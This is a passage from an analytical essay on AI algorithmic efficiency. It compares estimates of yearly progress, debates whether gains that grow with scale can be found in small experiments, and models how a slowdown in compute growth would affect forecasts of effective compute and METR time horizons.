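The equation assumes that gains are scale-invariant. In an appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues discuss the possibility that progress raises $k$ instead of $b$. The gain would then grow with compute, as it does when a Transformer replaces an LSTM. They couldn't test this because they had too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

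Their data contain no obvious sign of it. The slope was 0.18 for the first Llama generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They also estimated how much capability improved each year among models with similar compute, from about $10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The yearly improvement ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points and did not rise steadily with compute. But each Llama generation has only four models, and each compute range has between three and ten, so noise could easily hide a real trend.

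### Better data

Better data, as well as scale-dependence, may explain rapid efficiency gains. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks scale-dependent gains and better data both contributed.

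Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress came from data, points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Developers also pay a lot for training data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over \$1 billion. This spending shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

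The best direct evidence is the experiment by Patel and Han, where six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0× and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7×. When they updated both together, efficiency grew 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so the combined gain was only about a third of the product, as in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

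Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute, and multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, will overestimate the total.

Patel and Han's result does not contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the logarithmic gain to the Transformer, because the two studies hardly overlap. Patel and Han's experiment leaves out both of the large scale-dependent changes. Their oldest recipe is from 2019, after the switch to Transformers, and they searched for the best balance between model size and training text at every compute budget, which removes most of the benefit of the Chinchilla correction.

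The studies also measure different things. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a collection of text, while Patel and Han measure the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests. Byrnes argues that better training data should help much more with benchmarks than with predicting a fixed collection of text. For instance, selecting educational web pages for training might help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting an ordinary web page. So data could explain most of the recent progress on benchmarks, and the Transformer most of the earlier fall in loss.

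Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a 2024 comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who made it claimed 10× for their own new dataset. The total of 3,360× leaves out data and tokenizers. Including factors of 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers would raise it to about 17,000×, close to the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The total is uncertain enough that the match may be luck.

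Byrnes checks his own account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs \$73, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software better suited to the chips | 2.5× |
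| Better data | 8× |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, and together they give 40×, or about 1.7× a year. That's close to the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured. Byrnes chose his numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence. But even if they are somewhat wrong, most of a 600-fold saving can come from sources other than better learning algorithms.

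More generally, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He says he is not an expert and wrote the post quickly. His estimate relies heavily on the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, so its agreement with their results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Recent progress is harder to explain by scale. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. The two explanations can overlap, since better data could change the scaling exponent.

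### Why yearly estimates range from 3× to 60×

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The post scores models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to show how quickly the lowest compute needed to reach that level fell.

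The median across capability levels was 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60×, which would halve the compute needed every two months. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Test scores of small models with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 |
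| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | 6× | Capability of frontier models, allowing for compute |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× | All training, including after pretraining |
| MIRI, median | 16× | Lowest compute that reaches an existing level of capability |
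| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | The same |

Much of the range comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods for the most capable models, whose developers have no better model to copy. MIRI's figures are for catch-up progress, and the Rosetta Stone's 6× is for frontier progress.

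Catch-up can be faster because developers can use distillation and know which abilities are possible and which tests people will use. Ho warns that tuning models to benchmarks can exaggerate progress, though he doubts that this explains most of the progress.

The first model to reach a performance level may also have used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap is due more to differences between the two companies than to a month of progress. MIRI fits lines to more than two models, but sometimes not many more, so an inefficient first model can still make the line much steeper.

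Even 60× a year is hard to believe as a lasting rate. After three years at that rate, a capability that first took $10^{25}$ FLOP would need only about $5\times10^{19}$, less than a fifth of the compute used in one of the small test runs for SmolLM3.

The statistical method matters almost as much as the definition. Ho and colleagues' main estimate from the Rosetta Stone data was 6× a year, with the benefit of compute estimated from the Llama families. Estimating that benefit from all models together gave 2.7× from the same data. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave 20×, and a method similar to MIRI's gave a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. Distilled models should speed up catch-up, but including them slightly lowered the main estimate, to 5×.

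As a simpler check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on the academic exam MMLU. He calculates that this improvement is equivalent to algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year, nearer to the frontier estimates than to MIRI's.

The high catch-up figures also make it harder to extend the results of Gundlach and colleagues beyond 2023. If progress still came mainly from methods that work best at large scale, developers with smaller budgets should benefit less than the leaders. But they seem to have caught up quickly in the period MIRI studied. Better data and copying from stronger models would explain that more easily than another change like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

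## Whether large-scale gains can be found in small experiments

Most past efficiency gains may have come from methods that work best at scale, but researchers didn't necessarily need large training runs to find them. A method can save far more compute in a frontier run than in a small one, but researchers may still be able to spot it in small runs if its gain grows steadily enough to extrapolate.

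### Extrapolating from runs where the new method loses

Take the earlier invented example, in which the scaling exponent is 0.065 for the old method and 0.1 for the new one, and the two are equally good at $10^{18}$ FLOP. A researcher who can afford only $10^{17}$ FLOP per run will see the new method lose every comparison:

| Training compute | New method's reducible loss, compared with the old method's |
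|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ FLOP | 27% higher |
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | 17% higher |
| $10^{17}$ FLOP | 8% higher |

If the researcher keeps only the methods that beat the baseline, she will drop this method. But its gap with the baseline narrows steadily as compute increases, and each method's results lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The two lines meet at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and extending them to $10^{24}$ FLOP gives a gain of 126×.

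The prediction is still useful when the measurements are noisy. If chance moves each measured reducible loss by about 1%, and she runs each method once at each of the three sizes, her prediction for $10^{24}$ FLOP would typically fall between about 60× and 250×. So six tiny runs could in principle identify a method that is extremely valuable in a run ten million times larger than any of them.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If poor settings raise the new method's reducible loss by 3% only in her largest run, the predicted gain drops from 126× to about 45×. The prediction also depends on the lines staying straight for another seven orders of magnitude, which she can't check without larger runs.

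Developers have successfully made predictions like this. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute. That prediction was for a single recipe, though, and the gain from one recipe over another is harder to predict because it depends on a small difference between two trends. Tian and colleagues predicted a gain of this kind in their mixture-of-experts study. A pair of larger models roughly confirmed the predicted gain of over 7×, but the extrapolation was only by a factor of about 30.

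The best-documented failure is Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. His team found a smooth trend in small runs, but the trend came partly from how they trained and measured the smallest models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule with better experiments, most of which were also far smaller than a frontier run.

Data filtering is a harder case because a small enough model may show no sign of an effect that appears at scale. In tests by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text eventually did better than most of the filtered versions, but the advantage showed up only in larger models. A researcher with only the smallest model would have had no trend to extrapolate.

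### The University of Chicago study

The claim that large gains need large experiments comes mainly from a team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Their paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), divides new methods into compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent advances, which help little or even hurt at low compute but help a lot at high compute.

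They classified seven methods and used published results to estimate most of the gains. The compute-dependent methods included the Transformer, with a gain of 20–50×, and mixture-of-experts models, with 7–11×. The compute-independent methods gave much smaller gains. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings each gave about 1.7×, while FlashAttention made training faster without reducing the number of operations.

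Josephson, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in his post for Epoch AI. He wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He reported a combined gain of about 3.5× on a model with about 165 million parameters, all of it from compute-independent methods.

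The current version of the study instead reports tests on two smaller models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The team trained a baseline of each size for 50,000 steps, then trained versions with each new method and found the step at which each first matched the baseline's final loss. A method that needed 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2×. If a method never matched that loss, the team used the method's own best loss as the target and found the step at which the baseline had reached it.

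| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

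The two compute-dependent methods helped more at the larger size, as the team expected. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half, even though they should, by the study's definition, have helped about equally at both sizes. The models are too close in size to extrapolate either trend safely.

Some of the figures for the larger model also contradict each other. Multi-query attention and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both lower than the baseline's 3.542, so they must have matched the baseline within 50,000 steps. By the team's method, that means a gain of at least 1×, but the reported gains are 0.93× and 0.96×. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already clearly useful at 110 million parameters.

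Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers not to reject a method on small tests alone if the researchers expect it to help mainly at scale. They quote a 2025 interview in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described researchers picking ideas that work well at small scale, then testing them at medium and larger scales. A process like that could miss the method in the invented example, unless the researchers also looked at how the gap was changing.

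### Where the largest advances began

A critic argued in the online discussion of Josephson's post that the team had answered the wrong question. He said a method doesn't have to work equally well at small scale, as long as researchers can use small experiments to find methods that will work at large scale. In his view, they can still do this when a method's gain grows predictably with scale.

He also disputed the history, noting that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose main runs used about $10^{19}$ FLOP, which one H100 can do in several hours. That's about seven orders of magnitude less than a current frontier run. He suspected the inventors used even less compute when they first had each idea.

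The team's own estimate for the Transformer supports him. It comes from translation models in the original 2017 paper:

| Transformer | Its training compute | Compute of a comparable older system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $3.3\times10^{18}$ FLOP | $7.7\times10^{19}$ FLOP | 23× |
| Big model | $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP | $1.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP | 52× |

The second comparison overstates the Transformer's gain, because the older system combined several models. But a gain of 20× or more was evidently visible in very small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found a clear advantage over the LSTM with even less compute. The Transformer's gain probably grew with scale, but researchers could detect it without training a huge model.

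Sanderson and colleagues classify a method by the scale at which its benefits are largest, not by the scale at which it was discovered. They say that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in smaller experiments. Josephson's claim about development is therefore stronger than their definition supports.

The critic's other main objection was about multi-query attention, the only compute-dependent method in the tests he saw. The team judged it by training loss, but its purpose is to make a finished model faster to run.

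When a Transformer writes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Normally each attention head, a part of the model that relates tokens to one another, has its own lists. Multi-query attention makes all the heads in a layer share one set, which divides the memory the lists need by the number of heads per layer. A hypothetical model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each list, at 2 bytes per number, would need 2.6 megabytes for every token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 262 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold. With shared lists, the same text would need about 4 gigabytes.

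A researcher can do this calculation without training a model. She needs an experiment only to test whether sharing makes the model worse, and small runs already gave some evidence about this. In the original 2019 tests, multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and translation quality barely changed.

The same is largely true of sparse attention, which the current version of the study adds. Each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons for $n$ tokens grows as $n\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n^2$. This cuts comparisons about 32-fold for 1,000 tokens and 1,000-fold for a million. The value of sparse attention depends mainly on the length of the text, and researchers can predict that part of the benefit from the formula.

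The critic acknowledged that developers probably used larger experiments to arrive at the versions of these methods in current models. He also acknowledged that his three examples are unusually large advances, which are easier to spot in small runs than typical improvements. He thought it quite plausible that the methods companies keep secret are much less predictable from small runs than the published ones.

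### How much compute published innovations took

Three examples are too few to show how much compute researchers usually need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the training runs reported in the paper that introduced it.

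| Innovation | Year | Compute for the reported experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ FLOP |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0\times10^{19}$ FLOP |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | $9.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | $1.9\times10^{21}$ FLOP |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | $1.05\times10^{23}$ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP |
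| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | $3.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP |

Half of the 36 entries took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP. Nine of these took negligible compute, and most of the nine are faster ways to do the same calculation. Such methods don't need a full training run, because the result is mathematically identical, but they may need many chips for a short test. Even multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive entry, took less than a thousandth of the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest pretraining runs.

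The experiments are getting larger, however. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. The hardware's computing capacity grew 2.1× a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028.

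Researchers are apparently using more compute to develop each method, but the compute for frontier runs has grown faster. If the compute for notable models grows 4.1× a year and the compute behind innovations grows 2.5×, the experiments shrink relative to those models by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or about 12 over five years.

Barnett warns that his totals leave out failed and unpublished experiments. His totals also often omit later work that confirmed a method at scale, which can take more compute than the original research. For Chinchilla's scaling law, he counts $1.05\times10^{23}$ FLOP. By the $6ND$ rule, training Chinchilla took about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, so his count must exclude that run, which tested the law at scale.

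A bigger problem for predicting large-scale gains is that every entry is a success. Barnett started from methods that developers had adopted in large models and traced their origins, so he couldn't tell how many other ideas had looked equally good in small runs and later failed. If nine out of ten fail, a company may need ten expensive tests to find each useful method, even though all ten ideas came from small experiments.

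The catalogue also counts every innovation equally. Even if half of the innovations could have come from small experiments, that half may not account for half of the efficiency gain. Barnett leaves measuring the size of each gain to future work.

### Whether "small" keeps growing

Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on a steady supply of near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1% of a company's compute. Researchers might instead be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of that compute.

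Davidson's evidence is historical. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the supply is enough for far fewer runs of that size. For example, if the largest runs grew 4× a year and the total supply grew 3×, the number of frontier-sized runs the supply could support would fall about 18-fold in a decade. He argues that if those runs were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

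This argument is incomplete if gains grow with scale, because old methods can become more valuable as training runs grow, so measured efficiency could keep rising even if researchers were finding fewer new ones. The number of researchers also grew rapidly, which could have made up for a shortage of large experiments. And the world's total supply of compute may not be the right measure, because a few companies do most frontier research and their share of it could have risen.

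Josephson called Davidson's argument fair, but thought it overlooked how much "small" experiments have grown at the leading companies. By a rough calculation, 100 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed can do about $2.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP in a week. That is 600 times the compute used for all the experiments in the Transformer paper, but only about 1/20,000 of the compute used for one of the largest pretraining runs.

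The two positions are fairly close, because Josephson thinks mid-sized experiments are probably enough, and that is much of what Davidson's argument requires. They could still disagree about whether the experiments will have to keep growing. Barnett's trend falls between the extremes, since experiments grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the largest models. But the published record doesn't show whether researchers needed the extra compute or used it because they had it.

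### Two pictures of discovery

Forethought contrasts two views of the supply of new methods. In one, researchers draw improvements from a single pool, whose contents don't depend on the size of their training runs. More compute lets them run more experiments, but a larger experiment is no more likely to turn up a good method than a smaller one. A method worth 3× today would still be worth 3× if they found it two years later.

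In the other picture, new pools of methods become available as compute grows. A method is worth finding only once training runs are large enough for it to matter, and researchers gradually exhaust each pool as more of them can afford experiments at that scale. A method that gives a 3× gain today might give 100× if it were found later, when runs were larger.

Larger runs can also make good methods easier to recognise. A new method has to beat a baseline that researchers have spent years tuning, so a poor implementation can hide a small gain. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, a poor implementation might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. At a smaller scale, they would need better judgement to see that a rough version was worth improving.

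The second picture depends on how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can compare trends reliably, they can already find a method from the next pool, because they can see its advantage growing while it is still small. The Transformer doesn't fit neatly into either picture, since researchers found it with little compute but it became more valuable as training runs grew.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a better candidate for a method that works only in larger models, because a small run may show no improvement. There are probably some methods like this and others whose gains do appear in small experiments, but nobody has measured how common each kind is.

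### Whether research follows the compute available

The methods found so far may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing compute led developers to methods that favour large runs. A company that expects to have ten times more compute in two years has good reason to look for methods that will use it well, and little reason to perfect one that helps only at today's scale.

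They illustrate this with an imaginary world in which people know exactly which model design would produce superintelligence but don't have enough compute to use it. We don't live in that world partly because researchers who are short of compute have little incentive to look for such a design, and couldn't test it if they found it. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

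Barnett similarly argues that with less compute, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. They might also develop methods that take less compute to discover and are more useful for smaller models. Evidence from a period when compute was plentiful could therefore overstate how much research needs large runs.

Academic work gives this argument some support. Seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, including AdamW and FlashAttention, came from academic researchers. The catalogue includes only innovations that proved useful in large models, so it would miss any that help only small ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants have made one small model train more than 20 times faster, is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues have in mind. But some of that speedup came from faster software, and contestants could borrow ideas from developers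 with far more compute.

One reason to expect less from a shift toward small-scale methods is that companies already want them, because small models are cheaper to serve to users and can run on people's own devices. If good small-scale methods were easy to find, developers would probably have found many of them already. A long halt in compute growth would strengthen the incentive to look for more, but there might not be enough left to replace the gains from larger runs.

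## What each source implies for a forecast when compute growth slows

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it will grow more slowly if training compute does. Whether efficiency growth also slows depends on where the gains come from. Once compute growth slows, forecasts that agree almost perfectly about the past can differ by a factor of about 50 within five years.

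### Three forecasting rules

The simplest approach is a calendar rule, under which efficiency grows by the same factor every year, say 3×, whatever happens to compute:

$$A(t) = A_0 \cdot 3^t$$

A forecaster who projects algorithmic progress at a constant yearly rate is assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace, since time itself does not improve algorithms.

Under a research rule, efficiency follows research effort. In the long run, the research equation makes the growth rate of efficiency equal to the return to research, $r$, times the average growth rate of the inputs:

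$$g_A = r\,(S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E)$$

Here $g_L$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of researchers and experiment compute, and $S_L$ and $S_E$ are their weights, which add up to 1.

Under a scale rule, efficiency follows the training compute of frontier runs, $C$:

$$A \propto C^{s}, \qquad g_A = s\,g_C$$

This rule applies the gain function for a single scale-dependent method to the whole field. With an exponent $s$ of 0.35, making frontier runs ten times larger raises efficiency about 2.2-fold. The rule can also represent methods that researchers discover only once they can afford larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that compute limits could prevent developers from finding such methods as well as benefiting from them.

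### Why the past fits all three

Suppose efficiency grew 3× a year, research effort also grew 3× a year, and the training compute of frontier runs grew 4.1× a year. If all three sources might have contributed, then

$$\ln 3 = a + b\ln 3 + s\ln 4.1$$

where $a$ is the growth that would have happened anyway, $b$ is the effect of research effort and $s$ is the effect of scale. There is one equation and three unknowns. The calendar rule fits perfectly with $a = \ln 3$, the research rule with $b = 1$ and the scale rule with $s = 0.78$, in each case with the other two terms at zero. So do endless mixtures.

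More years of data don't help separate the sources if everything keeps growing at the same steady rates. A statistical fit can separate them only if the inputs depart from their trends at different times, and by enough to be detectable despite the errors in measured efficiency. Those errors are large. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some efficiency estimates by close to a factor of ten.

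Comparing models of different sizes at the same date is more promising, because the calendar rule normally assumes equal progress at every size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain they expect from a decade of better hardware, and far below their estimate of 3,360-fold for 2023 compute budgets. This is evidence for a scale rule in pretraining up to 2023, but it depends on their long extrapolation. Ho's observation that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute is evidence against a scale rule.

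### One slowdown under each rule

Suppose growth in frontier training compute drops overnight from 4.1× to 1.5× a year and stays there for five years. The example also needs some assumptions about research:

- Experiment compute slows from 3× to 1.5× a year, while the number of researchers keeps tripling.
- Researchers and experiment compute have equal weights, and the return to research is 1.
- Efficiency growth settles at its new rate immediately.

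Under the calendar rule, efficiency still grows 3× a year. Under the research rule, it grows at $\sqrt{3 \times 1.5}$, or about 2.1× a year. Under the scale rule with an exponent of 0.35, it grows at $1.5^{0.35}$, or about 1.15× a year.

However, that exponent explains only part of past efficiency growth. With compute growing 4.1× a year, it gives efficiency growth of only 1.6× a year. A forecaster who believes the 3× figure must either raise the exponent to 0.78 or attribute the rest to another source.

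In a mixed case, the exponent stays at 0.35 and research accounts for the remaining 1.8× a year. After the slowdown, scale's contribution falls to 1.15× a year and research's to about 1.5×, for a combined 1.7×.

| Rule | Efficiency growth before | Efficiency growth after | Rise in efficiency over five years | Rise in effective compute over five years | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
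| Calendar | 3× | 3× | 243× | 1,800× | 3.0 |
| Research | 3× | 2.1× | 43× | 330× | 2.3 |
| Mixed | 3× | 1.7× | 16× | 120× | 1.9 |
| Scale, exponent 0.78 | 3× | 1.4× | 4.8× | 37× | 1.4 |
| Scale, exponent 0.35 | 1.6× | 1.15× | 2.0× | 15× | 1.4 |

Training compute itself rises 7.6-fold in every row. Without the slowdown, effective compute would have risen about 280,000-fold in the first four rows and 14,000-fold in the last.

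The final column shows how long the same progress would have taken before the slowdown. For five years of progress after the slowdown, both versions of the scale rule give 1.4 years, because efficiency growth falls in the same proportion as compute growth whatever the exponent is. A forecaster who accepts the scale rule therefore needs the exponent to estimate the size of the gains, but not to estimate how long a slowdown would delay progress.

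Some of these numbers are sensitive to details. For a company that has already switched to the new method, the exponent in the earlier invented example is about 0.54 instead of 0.35, so effective compute rises 23-fold over five years. The research rule is even more sensitive to its assumptions. If experiment compute were the only research input, efficiency would grow 1.5× a year and effective compute would rise 58-fold, which is closer to the scale rule's result than to the research rule's result in the table.

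The assumption that the number of researchers keeps tripling is also doubtful, especially if many of them are AI agents that need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a company can't easily treat labour and compute as separate inputs, because a shortage of chips limits both.

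### When the gains arrive

The table does not show differences in timing. Research gains respond to a slowdown with a lag, which would raise the five-year gain in effective compute from about 330-fold to about 470-fold if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 in the research equation.

Gains from scale may arrive in steps, because companies train larger frontier models only periodically. Suppose each generation uses ten times the compute of the last. If compute grows 4.1× a year, a new generation arrives about every 1.6 years, but at 1.5× a year, it takes 5.7 years. With an exponent of 0.35, each generation brings a 2.2-fold efficiency gain all at once, so at the slower rate, a forecaster who checked after five years might see no gain from scale and conclude that the gains had stopped. Smaller, more frequent increases in compute would make the gains more gradual.

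Companies can also postpone the slowdown in frontier runs by taking chips away from experiments. Suppose a company's total research compute grows 2.2× a year and final training runs start with 10% of it, the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. The company could make its training runs 5× larger each year, but their share would rise to 23% after one year and 52% after two. A third year of 5× growth would require more research compute than the company has.

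Over those two years, growth in experiment compute would fall to 1.9× and then 1.4×. The research rule predicts that efficiency would grow more slowly, while the scale rule predicts that it would grow faster than before, because the runs are growing faster. If the company published enough data, this would be a rare chance to test the rules against each other.

Without such a shift, forecasters would have to wait a while after a slowdown began to tell which rule is right. After two years, efficiency would have risen 9-fold under the calendar rule and about 6-fold under the research rule with its lag, a difference too small for current measurements to detect reliably. A pure scale rule would be easier to spot because efficiency would have risen less than 2-fold, even at the higher exponent.

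### Why compute growth may slow

One reason to expect compute growth to slow is that larger projects take longer to build, as *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues. The lead time is the delay between planning a project to build a new model and deploying the model.

| What the company needs to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
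| Rent chips | Under \$30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | \$30 million to \$1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | \$3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | \$10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | \$30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | \$300 billion | 4–5 years |

Because the returns are uncertain and an overestimate would be extremely expensive, Epoch AI expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Longer lead times therefore slow growth more than they would if investors paid for a thousandfold increase in advance. Compute investment grows 3.2× a year if each round takes two years, but only 1.6× if each takes five.

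Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI had over \$15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

Going from \$15 billion to \$1 trillion in ten years means average growth of about 1.5× a year in dollars. Computing power per dollar has been improving about 1.3× a year, so physical compute would grow about 2× a year. The slowdown in the common example is therefore harsher than the one Epoch AI projected. At 2× a year, efficiency would grow about 2.4× a year under the research rule and 1.3× under the scale rule with an exponent of 0.35.

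The estimate of lead times is rough. Epoch AI also mentions lead times growing by 8 months for each tenfold rise in compute, and considers 4 months plausible. Companies sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Developers can also save time by applying for permits before they have funding, or by opening a large site one building at a time.

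Newer figures don't yet show a slowdown. OpenAI has committed to spend about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly four times the annual rate of \$13 billion that Epoch AI estimated for mid-2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3× a year. The argument about lead times could still hold, because the longest delays come only when companies need new chip factories. Other obstacles are appearing. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and they warn that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever larger investments.

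### From compute growth to time horizons

Effective compute is hard to relate to anything a model can do, so some forecasters use METR's time horizon instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown.

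Whitfill and colleagues predict a larger effect. They begin by assuming that the time horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute, so $Y = F(AC)$. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. They then use a research rule in which experiment compute, $E$, is the only input:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

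If companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the same rate as the total. Calling that rate $g_{\text{total}}$,

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{total}}$$

The last step is to show that $\varepsilon$ is constant. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly steady rates. If $\lambda/\beta$ is also constant, $\varepsilon$ must be too, which means $F$ is a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons.

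A test of the power law used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. Adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data raised this to 95%. The slope implies that doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

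This is reasonable support for the power law, but it comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models.

The same equations yield an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of time horizons by $\varepsilon$ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the growth rate of efficiency. The result, about 3.5× a year, is close to the historical estimate of 3× and, unlike that estimate, includes improvements after pretraining. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

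### The projected delays

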